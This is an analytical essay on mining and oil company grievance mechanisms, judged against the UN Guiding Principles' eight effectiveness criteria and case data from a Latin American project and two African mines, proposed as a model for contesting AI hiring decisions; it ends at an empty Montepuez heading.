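# Extractive industry grievance mechanisms as a template for contesting AI decisions

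## Operational grievance mechanisms and the eight UN criteria

An operational grievance mechanism is a procedure that a company runs, or takes part in, to receive and resolve complaints from people its operations affect. Mining and oil companies run many of them, often as a small complaints office near the site that keeps a register of cases. Since 2011 the United Nations has had eight criteria for judging such procedures, and they apply to companies in every industry. The mining and oil mechanisms are therefore a possible template for contesting decisions by AI systems, and their record can be used to check whether the template works.

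Two invented cases illustrate the complaints such a procedure has to handle. In the first, cracks open in the wall of a villager's house after three weeks of drilling at the site next door. She goes to the company's complaints office, an officer photographs the wall, and a mason repairs it some weeks later. In the second, a man in another country applies for a warehouse job and is rejected within minutes because the employer's screening software marked him down for a two-year gap in his work record, when he was caring for his father. He complains, a recruiter reads his file, and the employer invites him to an interview.

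Both complainants got something, but the rig may drill just as close to the next house, and the software will keep marking down applicants who stayed home to care for a sick parent. Each complaint therefore raises the questions of whether the complainant got a remedy and whether the practice that caused the harm changed.

### What the Guiding Principles ask of companies

The criteria come from John Ruggie, whom the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2005 as Special Representative on business and human rights. Ruggie (2011), in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, set out 31 principles with a commentary on each. The Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011, and the United Nations (2011) published the official edition under the same title. The principles create no new obligations in international law, and they cover businesses of every size and sector, including software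 vendors and coal mines.

The principles have three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, regulation and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means acting with due diligence (a continuing effort to find and prevent harm) and dealing with the harm they are involved in. The third pillar is access to remedy, both through courts and outside them. Ruggie included it because even the most concerted efforts cannot prevent all abuse.

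Principle 22 belongs to the second pillar. A company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, through a legitimate process. The duty is weaker where the company did neither and the harm is only linked to its products or services through a business partner. It may then take a role in the remedy, but the principle does not require it to provide one. (The line between contributing and being linked gets harder to draw when one organisation builds a system and another uses it on people.)

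Under Principle 29, companies should establish or take part in an effective operational grievance mechanism for the individuals and communities they may harm. The mechanism is meant to accept a wide range of complaints. Ruggie defined a grievance as a perceived injustice that gives a person or group a sense of entitlement, which can rest on law, a contract, a promise, custom or a general notion of fairness. A villager who complains about drilling does not have to show that it broke a law or violated a human right, or go to court first.

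Ruggie gave these mechanisms two functions. The first is to provide information. People who live near an operation report harm as it happens, and the company can analyse trends and patterns in their complaints to find systemic problems and adapt its practices. The second is to provide early remedy, so that the company can put harm right directly before it compounds and the dispute escalates. A company can provide remedy without learning from the complaints, for example by repairing damaged walls again and again without asking why it drills so close to houses.

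### Where the criteria came from

Ruggie's mandate replaced an earlier UN initiative that had tried to place human rights duties directly on companies under international law. That initiative had divided business and advocacy groups and found little support among governments. In 2008 Ruggie proposed six criteria for any grievance mechanism outside the courts: legitimacy, accessibility, predictability, equitability, rights-compatibility and transparency. For company-level mechanisms he added a seventh, that they should work through dialogue.

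Five pilot projects then tested the criteria with companies in 2009 and 2010. *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholder Grievance Mechanisms* (Rees, 2011) reports the results. Four companies designed or revised a mechanism to fit the criteria: the Cerrejón coal mine in Colombia, Sakhalin Energy's oil and gas project in Russia, the Esquel garment factory in Vietnam, and the supermarket chain Tesco with fruit farms in South Africa. The fifth project reviewed work that Hewlett-Packard had already done with two suppliers in China.

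Ruggie's term "road-tested" slightly overstates what the pilots achieved. Design took so long that three of the four new mechanisms started late, which left little time to observe them in operation. The project team worked mainly with the companies, which also paid the facilitators' basic costs, and the team had only limited contact with potential complainants. It could not assess whether individual outcomes respected human rights. The pilots did show that managers in very different industries could use the criteria, and they identified where the wording was inadequate for those managers. Later studies would have to examine how complainants fared.

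The wording changed a good deal as a result, and the list grew. The criteria used in the pilots did not include learning from complaints, but a companion guide from Harvard's Kennedy School did, and the companies discussed it. Ruggie added it after the pilots as a separate criterion.

Angelini criticises the revisions in *Operational-level Grievance Mechanisms*, a 2022 teaching note that traces the concept back to mediation, in which two parties try to settle one dispute. The early Harvard guide relied on complainants' participation, and on third parties where needed, to offset the company's power. Angelini found both weaker in the 2011 text, which also treats the mechanism more as part of a company's due diligence than as part of a victim's right to a remedy. The origin in mediation matters for the second of the two questions because a procedure built around single disputes does not easily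 accommodate a harm that a hundred people suffer in the same way.

### The eight criteria

Seven of the eight criteria in Principle 31 apply to any grievance mechanism outside the courts, whether a State or a company runs it. The eighth applies only to operational mechanisms. *Improving accountability and access to remedy for victims of business-related human rights* (2020), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), gives the fullest account of what meeting the criteria takes in practice. It drew on more than 100 interviews and over 200 reports and submissions. For each criterion, a company can appear to comply while the complainant gains nothing.

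A **legitimate** mechanism must be accountable for fair process, and the people it serves must be able to trust it. OHCHR asks for an appropriate degree of independence from the business under complaint, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. A company can appear to meet this standard by setting up an oversight panel that is not independent of management. At the Vietnamese garment factory, the overseers were a senior manager from head office and a trade union representative who was also part of management. Rees conceded that the independence of both was open to challenge.

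The pilots also changed this criterion the most. The version they tested called for a governance structure independent enough that no party could interfere with a case. Rees concluded that the ultimate test was whether people trusted the mechanism enough to use it, and the final text puts trust first. Angelini objected that using a mechanism is different from trusting it. This seems right, since a villager with no lawyer and no court within a day's travel may well use an office she distrusts. The final wording still requires accountability for fair conduct, so only part of the original safeguard was lost.

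A mechanism is **accessible** if everyone it is meant for knows about it and those who face barriers to using it get help. The barriers Ruggie had in mind include language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal. To meet the criterion, a mechanism needs several points of entry, no fee, materials in the right languages, protection against retaliation and some way for people to complain together. The draft criterion required companies to publicise the mechanism, but the final one requires that people know about it, which advertising does not ensure. On Sakhalin, the project team stopped people in the street who had never heard of the mechanism, some of them standing under an enormous advertisement for it in the town square. Rees's sensible explanation was that information about complaints is dry, and people do not retain it until they have something to complain about.

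**Predictable.** A mechanism should have a clear procedure with an indicative time for each stage, make the possible outcomes clear, and provide a way to check that the company carries them out. The villager should learn at the start whether the office can pay for a wall, how long a decision takes, and what she can do if the mason never comes. Companies can easily publish deadlines and then ignore them. Vietnamese law set strict deadlines for the garment factory, but its managers discovered that they had been missing them by a wide margin only when they organised the data for the pilot. Performance then improved dramatically. At Sakhalin Energy, the database alerted senior management if the person responsible for a complaint missed the deadline.

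**Equitable.** Complainants should have reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair, informed and respectful terms. The villager needs an adviser who understands ground vibration and does not work for the driller. OHCHR adds that complainants should get copies of the relevant evidence, a chance to comment before any material decision, a record of the reasons, and a way to challenge the outcome. Companies in the pilots found this criterion hard to justify internally, since it can mean paying for the other side's adviser. Rees answered that people who settle without the information they need may later feel duped, and the grievance then returns in a worse form. A mechanism meets this criterion only on paper if its complaint form says complainants may bring an expert but none of them in the district can afford one.

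A **transparent** mechanism should keep the parties informed about the progress of their case and publish enough about its performance for the public to have confidence in it. Useful information includes how many complaints were rejected and why, the outcomes, and how satisfied complainants were, with names withheld where disclosure would put someone at risk. Angelini noted that companies have tended to develop indicators such as the number of grievances received and the time taken to resolve them. These indicators measure activity, so an office that rejected every complaint within a week would score well on both.

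**Rights-compatible.** Outcomes and remedies should accord with internationally recognised human rights, even though most complainants never use the language of rights. Somebody has to ask the injured person what remedy would help, consider whether it could itself do harm, and check later whether it worked. A company can cite the Universal Declaration in its policy and still pay compensation from a fixed price list that nobody has compared with the injuries. Angelini cites a 2021 analysis of 256 companies by New England Law in Boston, in which only a few used the term "human rights" when describing the complaints they accept. Most referred to unlawful or unethical conduct. Companies can have a tactical reason to avoid the phrase. At Cerrejón, complaints under a human rights heading alarmed other departments, and the company won their cooperation more easily once it housed the new complaints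 office elsewhere.

**A source of continuous learning.** A mechanism should draw lessons both for improving its own procedure and for preventing future grievances and harms. OHCHR treats these separately, and the difference between them matters more than anything else on the list. Improving the procedure requires feedback from users, proper records and tracking of how the grievance office performs. Preventing harm requires an office that can tell the company what harm its operations do and to whom, what to change, and how to verify afterwards that the change worked. A company can shorten the complaint form, add a telephone line and report all this as learning without changing how it drills. Ruggie's commentary says that regular analysis of complaints can enable the office to "identify and influence" practices that ought to change. The office cannot order the company to change them.

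The last criterion, that a mechanism be **based on engagement and dialogue**, applies only to operational mechanisms. The company should consult the people who will use the mechanism about its design and performance, and should seek agreed solutions through dialogue. Ruggie reasoned that a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If a case needs a ruling, an independent third party should give it. Cerrejón's procedure let the complainant join the investigator on the first visit, a small step that is probably very valuable. A company can imitate dialogue by holding a meeting where it explains a decision it has already made and asks for a signature. Rees distinguished between proposing a solution and decreeing one, which makes the company both "accused" and "judge".

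It is hard to say how many mechanisms exist only on paper, but the UN office concluded in 2020 that few mechanisms outside the State were fulfilling their intended role, and that the remedies they gave were usually partial at best. A 2022 Know the Chain assessment of 129 companies, cited by Angelini, covers supply chains rather than mines. About 71% of the companies disclosed a mechanism open to their suppliers' workers, but only 23% offered evidence of one operating in practice. An Oxfam briefing for companies also describes many mechanisms as compliance-driven and disconnected from the people they should serve. A bad mechanism can be worse than none because, as Ruggie warned, it can add disrespect to the original injury.

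### Courts, unions and the limits of a company office

A company grievance office has an advantage over a court because it is close to the harm and the company controls the rig, the money and the mason who does repairs. But it lacks independence. OHCHR contrasted it with mechanisms run by outside bodies, which complainants find more credible but which can offer them less. Neither kind provides everything an effective remedy needs.

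The Guiding Principles give companies' operational grievance mechanisms a supporting role. Effective courts are at the core of access to remedy, and State institutions are the foundation of the wider system, within which operational mechanisms offer early recourse. These mechanisms can complement collective bargaining and a company's wider engagement with communities but cannot substitute for either. Ruggie also said that companies should not use them to undermine legitimate trade unions in labour disputes or to close off access to courts and other complaint bodies. If someone alleges a crime, the company will typically have to cooperate with the courts.

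The 2020 guidance turns the second prohibition into working rules. A mechanism should not require people to give up the right to seek a remedy elsewhere as a condition of access or participation. Dissatisfied complainants should be able to withdraw and take the case to another body. The rule on access plainly covers a promise that the company demands before it will accept a complaint. Read narrowly, it may not cover a legal waiver in the usual sense, which is a complainant's promise not to sue, given at the end in exchange for a remedy. The effect on the villager is much the same, because once she has signed, she can no longer take the company to court over the wall.

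The rule about unions addresses a different danger, which is that company mechanisms tend to handle complaints one person at a time. Angelini argues that this does particular damage to collective rights, such as the right to organise or to bargain over pay, because it isolates workers and exposes them to retaliation. It also splits a shared problem into separate files that nobody compares. In the foreword to the UN office's later guide to the remedy principles, OHCHR (2024), High Commissioner Volker Türk wrote that effective remedy often depends on how well different mechanisms support and reinforce each other. On that view, a complaints office that weakens the local union or keeps cases out of court has done harm, even if its own complainants are satisfied.

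### Individual remedy, system correction and containment

An individual remedy is what one complainant receives, such as an apology, compensation, a repair or a reversed decision. A system correction changes the practice, rule or model that caused the harm, so that others are not harmed in the same way. The UN's idea of remedy covers both, since Ruggie's list includes apologies, compensation and guarantees that the harm will not recur. But companies can deliver one without the other. The employer can interview the man it wrongly refused and still keep the rule about gaps in the work record, or it can drop the rule from next year's software without ever writing to him.

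Cerrejón's railway shows, on a small scale, the difference between an individual remedy and a correction. Trains from the mine kept killing goats that belonged to communities along the line. The company had once paid compensation, an individual remedy, but stopped after finding goats tied to the tracks several times. More complaints came in, and during the pilot the company treated them as a pattern and began to draft a new policy. The policy might include compensation in kind, and would include talks on how communities could keep their animals off the line. Fewer goats on the track would be a correction, but the company was still drafting the policy when Rees wrote.

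The third possibility is containment, in which the company receives and closes complaints without changing the practice that caused them, while other routes, such as courts or protest, grow weaker. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the officers are kind and quick, the villager is pleased with her wall, and the mechanism scores respectably on most of the eight criteria. Staff may be unable to tell containment from correction for years.

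An outsider can check for three signs. One is a dated decision that changed what the company does and can be traced to the complaints that prompted it. A new minimum distance between rigs and houses or a rewritten screening rule would count, but a paragraph about lessons learned would not.

Another indicator is a fall in repeat complaints of the same kind. Angelini, drawing on work by the legal scholar Scheltema, notes that similar grievances recurring over time may mean that nobody has dealt with the cause. A fall is weaker evidence that someone has, because complaints also fall when people give up. Registered complaints at Sakhalin Energy dropped dramatically, which the company attributed to the end of construction. This was largely correct, but indigenous residents were also unaware of the mechanism or choosing not to use it. Rees concluded that a drop is informative only if other indicators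 rule out a loss of trust or access, and that an early rise can be a good sign. It helps to compare the number of complaints with the amount of activity, such as holes drilled or applications screened, and to ask people who have never complained.

The remaining sign is that complainants can still sue, go to a regulator, join a union or protest without losing their remedy or facing retaliation. The settlement papers will show whether they signed that freedom away, and interviews may show whether they are too afraid to use it. This sign also affects how far the complaint count can be trusted. If people could go elsewhere and do not, their silence is some evidence that the harm has stopped. But a falling count could just as well be containment if they have signed away the right to sue or are afraid to speak.

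## Case records from inside a mining grievance office

Researchers seldom get to read a company's complaint files, but Parejo, Salcito and Wielga (2026) did for *Operational-Level Grievance Mechanisms: Analysis of Structure & Process*, which covers everything people submitted to one mining project's complaints office between February 2020 and June 2024. They wrote it for NomoGaia, a research organisation that works on business and human rights. The company gave them access to its database and let them talk to all the staff involved. They read the letters, minutes and evidence in the case files, interviewed staff and complainants, and followed the office for 18 months from January 2023.

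The project is in rural Latin America and belongs to a North American parent company. Four nearby towns live on farming and artisanal mining, which is small-scale digging, often without a licence. The company has not begun to mine, and most of the land clearing and construction is still to come. But exploration drilling has already affected homes, roughly 200 households are eligible for resettlement, and police are removing some of the artisanal mines. A working mine would probably produce more complaints and more serious ones.

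NomoGaia normally names the companies it studies. It withheld this one's name mainly because it could not guarantee complainants' safety, but also because it was helping the company improve the mechanism and saw no need for outside pressure. It took no payment. Without the name, nobody else can check the findings against court files or the local press. The researchers were also partly describing changes they had recommended themselves, mostly in September 2023, and they did not compare cases from before and after that date. A company that opens its whole database to outsiders probably handles complaints better than most, so I expect its faults to be more typical of the industry than its strengths.

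### The path of a complaint

The office sorts what it receives into requests, claims and complaints. A request, such as one for a donation to a youth football event, is unrelated to harm. A claim expresses discontent with the company or its effects, while a complaint alleges damage or loss and seeks compensation. The procedure's drafters expected complaints to lead to payment and claims to lead to changes in how the company operated. The intake form would then have separated cases calling for an individual remedy from those calling for a system correction. However, staff did not apply the distinction consistently, and claims and complaints follow the same path.

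If the villager with the cracked wall lived beside this project, she would most likely take her complaint to a community office, since people filed 70% of cases in person and none through the company's website. Staff would help her with the form if she had trouble writing, then give her a receipt with a case number, an outline of the procedure and an expected response time. If she was afraid to give her name, she could file anonymously and get the company's answer through the local government's ombudsman. Ten of the 173 claims and complaints were anonymous. The procedure offers no protection against retaliation other than confidentiality.

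The office then assigns the case to the department accountable for the problem, so a complaint about drilling is investigated by someone responsible for drilling. The company has no investigation guideline and no minimum standard of evidence. The burden of proof is on the complainant. Some officers look for evidence on their own initiative, but some cases close because the complainant does not produce any within a short time. The villager would therefore have to prove to the drilling department that its work cracked her wall. In complicated cases the company can convene a committee that includes her and staff from several departments.

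Until September 2023 the investigator also decided the case alone, wrote the reply and closed the file once the reply was sent. The manager of the grievance office now reviews each decision before it goes out. This reduces the conflict of interest, but the manager works in the Sustainability Department, which also contains the teams for resettlement and artisanal mining. That department received 90 of the 167 cases that had closed by the end of the study. In cases like those, the reviewer works in the department that received the case, and no outsider has a say in the decision. Leaving outsiders out is probably common, since BMZ, the German development ministry, assessed a number of mining companies and found that their grievance processes often do not involve third parties.

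The company delivers its answer in a meeting or a letter and asks the complainant to sign that she received it, which does not mean she agrees with it. The company closed 33% of the cases without a signature. Some people refuse to sign and others are unable to, so the figure is only a rough indicator of dissatisfaction. Since September 2023 a witness has had to record why the signature is missing, though the witness can be a company employee.

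A complainant who disagrees with the answer cannot appeal. Staff tell her to file a new case, which may well go back to the same department. The public procedure also says that she is free to go to court or elsewhere and that the company will not penalise her for it, which counts in the company's favour because it leaves outside routes open, at least on paper. By contrast, many mining companies' mechanisms include an appeal stage with a trusted third party, according to *Handling and Resolving Local-Level Concerns and Grievances* (2019), guidance from an industry body, the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM). Often a community representative sits on the appeal panel with company officials.

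### From 2,591 submissions to 64 remedies

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All submissions, February 2020 to June 2024 | 2,591 |
| Claims and complaints | 173 |
| Of these, closed by the time of the review | 167 |
| Closed with some record of follow-up, and evaluated in full | 162 |
| Company ordered a remedy | 64 |
| Company carried out the remedy | No log |

The largest drop came at the first step, when the researchers set aside more than 2,400 requests because, under the company's definitions, they did not concern harm. But 411 of these were about resettlement, including requests to be added to the scheme, and 730 were about formalisation, the state process that turns an informal mine into a legal one. Someone who believes the company wrongly left her household off the resettlement list has a grievance in Ruggie's sense, however the office classifies her request. The true number of grievances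 was therefore probably higher than 173.

The company ordered a remedy in 64 of the 162 cases, or 40%. Of the other 98, it judged some to be outside its responsibility, rejected others on their merits, and closed eight resettlement cases with a promise to study the matter. The complainants in those eight cases never received a final answer.

It is harder to establish whether the company carried out the remedies it ordered. Parejo and colleagues found that it kept no log of this. They also report that since September 2023 the manager has checked that the company has paid compensation or completed other measures before a case closes. Both findings can be true if staff checked each file but nobody compiled the results. The check covers only about the last nine months of a record that spans more than four years, so remedies ordered in earlier cases may never have been carried out.

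The researchers left the effectiveness of the 64 remedies to a companion report. NomoGaia (2026) now lists a company-level outcome report on its website, dated 2 April 2026, though this is probably the posting date, since everything else on the list has the same one. The process study alone shows that the company promised something in two out of five cases, but not that the complainants received it.

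A complainant's chances also varied a great deal with the department that received the case.

| Department or team | Cases evaluated | Remedy ordered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettlement | 48 | 14 | 29% |
| Labour | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| Socio-environmental affairs | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Procurement | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Land management | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Artisanal mine formalisation | 15 | 2 | 13% |
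| Legal | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Operational support | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Four others combined | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Some of this variation is legitimate, since the departments handle different problems. Many resettlement complaints were rejected because they asked the company to change the recorded members of a household after the deadline, and that reason is clear in the files. Other departments did not always explain why they had rejected a case. The security team had only two cases, both about incidents in the project area. It dealt with one and rejected the other as outside the company's jurisdiction. With numbers this small, I would not read much into any single percentage, but the company had no common test for which cases to accept, and that alone could produce inconsistent results.

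People who filed more than once brought 39 of the 162 cases, and three of them brought five each on behalf of their communities. Most of the repeat cases about resettlement and formalisation came from people who disputed a finding that their earlier case was out of scope. The procedure has no appeal, so their objections were recorded as new complaints. Anyone using repeat complaints as a sign that a harm is recurring would have to separate one person's repeat filings from different people's complaints about the same harm.

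### The 15-day deadline

The company had committed to resolving every submission within 15 working days, with one extension of 15 days if it needed more information. Staff believed the law required this, and the database alerted them when a reply was due. The deadline encouraged quick replies more than repairs, because a case could count as resolved as soon as the reply went out. An officer could meet it by writing on day 14 that the company would look into a cracked wall, but would usually miss it by keeping the file open until a mason had repaired the wall.

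Parejo and colleagues found that staff rushed to close cases before the deadline, whether or not anyone had implemented a remedy. This pressure appears to explain why eight resettlement cases ended with a promise of further study, although the researchers say only that the closures seem premature.

In September 2023 the researchers recommended treating the 15 days as a limit for acknowledging a submission. Claims and complaints now stay open longer while staff investigate and arrange a remedy. The company told the researchers it had stopped "being controlled by the timing deadline" and started to monitor whether actions took place. It has not added the change to its written policy, so a new manager could return to the old practice without breaking any rule.

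The other changes were sensible too. Staff began to write a proper history of each case, where earlier files had sometimes held only photographs or an attendance list. They also restricted access to confidential cases. The grievance team received human rights training and started a log of problems with the mechanism. These changes all improve procedure, which is the easier of the two kinds of learning that OHCHR distinguishes. They might help the grievance team argue that other departments should act differently, but none of them changes how the company drills, resettles households or deals with artisanal miners.

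### Police closures of artisanal mines

The company holds the mining title to the land and must by law report any informal mine it finds there to the authorities. Police can then close the mine at any time. Some of the artisanal miners who lost their livelihood this way complained to the company, which found the complaints out of scope because the police are responsible for closing mines.

The procedure does not actually set any limits on what the office can consider. Staff worked with an informal idea of the company's responsibilities, and that idea depended on who had carried out the final act. The police did close the mines, and the company cannot tell them to stop. It also has a fair defence in its legal duty to report. But Parejo and colleagues argue that the closures affect the miners' rights to a livelihood and to security of person, and that the company's presence causes them. On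 their account the company has at least some responsibility for what follows from its reports. (An employer could rule out complaints about a vendor's screening software on the same reasoning.)

The company also controls more of the process than its answer to the miners suggests. It has never surveyed its mining title for artisanal mines. Its staff find and report them one at a time, so a miner may have no warning that his mine is about to close. Some miners want to carry on for as long as they can, while others are trying to get a licence. The researchers traced many of the complaints to the company having no systematic way of working alongside these miners. The company could survey the title, give advance notice and agree on an order for dealing with applications, all without breaking the law.

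When the company rules a complaint out of scope, the office does not investigate any of this. The miner receives an answer, the case closes, and some months later another miner files the same complaint. Each decision may be defensible under the company's narrow view of its role, but as long as the company holds that view, the cause remains outside the office's remit.

The files recorded the repeat filers, the department and the outcome, which was enough to reveal the pattern. But the researchers found that nobody had used the mechanism to draw systematic conclusions. Staff had not even classified claims and complaints by type of concern, the obvious first step. NomoGaia's *Recommendations for Complaint Mechanisms* (2026) advises operators to use case data to identify patterns of harm and feed the lessons back into company systems. This company had the data, a specialist team and management's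 backing. Parejo and colleagues called the mechanism a serious investment and a functioning one, which I think is fair, but in four years of handling complaints the company had not examined what they had in common.

### What companies publish about their grievance offices

The project does not publish the outcomes of complaints, so a villager deciding whether to complain cannot find out how earlier complainants fared. This lack of transparency is common in other industries too. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses large companies, found that 76% of the companies in its 2023 benchmark offered a grievance mechanism to people outside the company, up from 46% in 2017. Only 5% showed that they were building trust by making the mechanism predictable and transparent.

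When mining companies do publish grievance figures, they often report speed. MMG (2026), which operates on three continents, gives the average number of days it took to resolve grievances at four sites.

| Site | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Khoemacau | 41.93 | 67.83 |
| Kinsevere | 67.24 | 45.00 |
| Las Bambas | 93.53 | 56.98 |
| Rosebery | 112.24 | 89.31 |

MMG deserves credit for publishing a figure for each site, including one that got worse. But the table omits how many grievances there were, what they concerned, what complainants received and whether the mine changed anything. The average at Las Bambas fell by 39%, which could mean that the company repaired walls faster or that it closed files faster. The rise at Khoemacau is just as ambiguous. At the Latin American project, the reform that made staff wait for remedies also made cases last longer, so a table like MMG's would have shown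 that improvement as worse performance.

In its 2019 guidance, the industry body ICMM criticised the same two indicators as Angelini, case counts and resolution times, and warned that a time target can encourage staff to close cases at the expense of joint fact-finding or expert advice. Its list of indicators goes beyond speed and volume to include the share of grievances that end in an agreed outcome, users' satisfaction, and the number of times a substantiated grievance led to a change in policy or procedure. ICMM advises companies to check any such change against what local people see and against repeat complaints on the same issue.

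That last indicator comes close to measuring system correction, and it would be a considerable advance if mining companies published it. It goes further than an article summarised in NomoGaia's *Pillar III* (2026), which argues that the law should make companies disclose how accessible their mechanisms are, how they handle complaints and what remedies they provide, but does not list changes in practice. However, ICMM's indicator counts only grievances that the company has substantiated, so it would have excluded the artisanal miners' complaints, which the company had already ruled out of scope.

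## Monitors' figures from independent mechanisms at two African mines

At the Latin American project, the department responsible for a problem investigated complaints about it, and nobody outside the company took part in the decision. The Williamson diamond mine in Tanzania and the Montepuez ruby mine in Mozambique each have an independent grievance mechanism instead, in which investigators and decision-makers are meant to act separately from the company. The complaints at these mines are also far more serious. People living nearby allege that guards and police shot, beat or raped them, in many cases after they had entered the site to dig for stones.

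Both mechanisms came out of legal claims brought by the London law firm Leigh Day. In a 2019 settlement, Gemfields, the company behind the Montepuez mine, agreed to compensate 273 people and to set up a mechanism for victims whom Leigh Day had not represented. The settlement also barred Leigh Day from bringing further claims about earlier events, so those victims could not have the firm sue on their behalf. Petra Diamonds, which then owned part of the Williamson mine, settled in May 2021 and promised a mechanism for severe human rights abuses connected to the mine's security operations.

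### Who pays and who appoints

Petra pays for the independent grievance mechanism (IGM) at Williamson, according to the IGM Independent Monitor's *Fourth Independent Monitor Report* (2025). Petra appointed the accounting firm PwC as secretariat, and PwC appointed everyone else who handles cases, so Petra is one step removed from the people who rule on complaints. A fact-finding team investigates, a panel of experts decides, and a separate review panel hears challenges to the decisions. Petra itself chose the monitors, Frank Femi Omere and Harold Sungusia, who assess the mechanism against the UN criteria and have published four reports on it. The reports contain plenty of criticism, so being appointed by Petra does not seem to have silenced them.

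Complainants at Williamson must meet an "evidential threshold", which the monitors do not define as a particular standard of proof. In the first public report, the IGM Independent Monitor (2023) argued that the threshold should be lower where abuse was common. Reports of injuries by the mine's guards had been consistent over long periods, which makes any one account more believable. Evidence is also hard to find years later, and trauma damages memory. A lower threshold can let in false claims, and the monitors expected a sizeable share of the complaints to lack merit, but they said the mechanism exists to give remedy to people who suffered severely, not to disprove grievances.

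The first version of the mechanism at Montepuez opened in February 2021. A local consultancy supplied the secretariat, a fact-finding team investigated claims, and a panel of five people from civil society, research institutions and the local community decided them. The panel used the balance of probabilities, upholding a claim if it was more likely true than not. Gemfields hired another consultancy, Synergy Global Consulting, as monitor, and presumably pays for the whole mechanism, since it undertook to set it up.

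Gemfields replaced this version in 2023. If investigators now think the harm probably happened, the case goes to mediation, where the parties negotiate a remedy instead of receiving a ruling from the panel. The standard of proof seems much the same. Gemfields' *Corporate Pillar Member Annual Report 2024* (2025), which the company submitted to an international initiative on security and human rights, says the mine's own operating company runs the mechanism. It does not say who chooses the investigators or mediators, so it is hard to judge how independent they are.

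### Williamson's figures in May 2025

The IGM Independent Monitor visited Williamson in May 2025, two and a half years after the mechanism opened, and published a count for each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Grievances lodged before intake closed on 31 January 2024 | 5,830 |
| Complainants the mechanism tried to contact | 5,573 |
| Of these, complainants it could not reach | 2,043 |
| Cases accepted for investigation | 2,845 |
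| Cases investigated | 2,278 |
| Cases decided | 1,760 |
| Met the evidence threshold | 716 |
| Did not meet it | 1,044 |
| Settlement agreements signed | 391 |
| People paid | 214 |

Fewer than 4% of the grievances lodged had led to a payment, while 41% of the decided cases had met the threshold. Neither percentage is a success rate, because the first counts pending grievances as failures and the second excludes cases that ended before the panel saw them.

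Of the cases accepted for investigation, 1,085 (38%) were still undecided, and they may not turn out like the earlier ones. By the end of June 2023, the panel had decided eight cases and found that one met the threshold, so a projection of the final result from the pilot would have been badly wrong.

The number of signed agreements, only slightly more than half of the 716 successful cases, is also misleading on its own because the panel had decided 568 cases without yet telling the complainants. If we roughly assume that 41% of those cases succeeded too, about 230 people had won and did not know it, and some 80% of the people who knew they had won had already signed.

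The mechanism lost the most complainants before any investigation, when it could not reach 37% of the people it tried to contact. Many complainants had registered with the mine's operating company before the mechanism opened, and the delay probably made some of them harder to find. The mechanism was still inviting people it had not reached to come back in May 2025, so this loss was not final. Complainants in the 635 cases that staff ruled out of scope were worse off, because people rejected at that stage have no right to a review.

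Still, outsiders can see from the table that 177 people at Williamson had signed an agreement and were waiting for their money. The Latin American company could not have reported such a figure, because it kept no log of the remedies it carried out.

The process was not quick, even though the mechanism was independent. The mechanism and its service providers had 26 staff when full operations began after the pilot in mid-2023, and 55 by May 2025, when a panel member based at the site was delivering about ten decisions a day. On their previous visit, the monitors had found staff under pressure from performance targets that appeared to favour quantity over quality. The 15-day deadline at the Latin American office had a similar effect. The mechanism then changed the targets to put more weight on quality, and the monitors found the staff far calmer.

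### Underpaid awards and unequal reviews

The panel had set minimum awards of 40 million Tanzanian shillings for rape and 20 million for severe beatings and shootings. But the IGM Independent Monitor examined 15 cases and found four men who had received between 3 and 5 million for injuries that included a gunshot wound, a broken bone and a dislocated shoulder. The mechanism had classified all four cases simply as beatings.

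Guards had beaten one of these men so badly that people took him for dead and left him in the morgue, where he regained consciousness. He was still having treatment years later. The panel accepted his account and awarded him 5 million shillings, a quarter of its minimum for severe violence.

The mechanism had already decided to review his case, and it agreed to look at the other three. The monitors also wanted it to reassess every severe-violence award below 20 million shillings that was not already under review, even if the complainant had not objected. They suggested searching the case database for words that describe such injuries. This would be a look-back review, a search of past decisions for other people harmed by a fault that a complaint revealed. It is probably the most useful proposal in the report, because people who do not know the minimum award cannot tell that they have received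 too little.

Complainants can also challenge a decision, which was impossible at the Latin American project. By May 2025, the review panel had received 297 applications and dealt with 225. The monitors read a sample of its decisions and thought them fair, though they did not report how many changed the outcome. Petra can apply for a review too, and can argue that an award above a certain amount is incorrect. Complainants cannot use that ground, so those who think an award is too low have to argue that the decision was unreasonable. The monitors asked the review panel to consider that argument even when the application cited the wrong ground.

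Until March 2025, the legal aid lawyers drafted complainants' applications without full access to the case files, so many applications were thin. The review panel also found that the mechanism's medical evidence was weak. In one case, a medical expert denied that a man had lost his hearing, apparently without giving him a proper hearing test.

The sessions at which complainants learn the outcome have similar faults. Excluding Petra from them had not given complainants much more power. In the three sessions the monitors watched, a panel member sat behind a desk and read out the whole decision, which the complainant was hearing for the first time. The lawyer then asked the complainant, in front of the panel member, whether to accept the offer. One recipient recalled being told that there was nothing to refuse, and being too frightened to object. All 15 people the monitors interviewed would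 have valued an apology, but nobody had raised the possibility with them.

Regular payments also brought reports of corruption. Staff told the monitors that people had offered panel members a share of the compensation in return for a favourable decision. The mechanism was also investigating allegations against some of its own staff. The monitors did not think the corruption was systemic, but local councillors reported that all 12 surrounding villages doubted the mechanism would treat claimants fairly.

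### The sale of the mine

In May 2025, Petra sold its remaining stake in Williamson to Pink Diamonds Investments. Petra said it would continue to meet its commitments to the mechanism, which the IGM Independent Monitor considered consistent with Petra's legal obligations under the agreement with Leigh Day. Those commitments affect the 177 people awaiting payment and everyone whose case was still open.

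But Petra no longer has any say over the guards. It owes remedies for past abuses at a mine that another company now controls, and that company was not a party to the 2021 agreement. A software firm could likewise sell its hiring tool to another company while still owing compensation to people the tool had wrongly rejected. Villagers repeatedly asked the monitors whether the new owners would keep addressing the old grievances after the mechanism closed, and the monitors had no answer. The monitors expected their next visit to be the last before their closing report.

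### Delays and mediation at Montepuez

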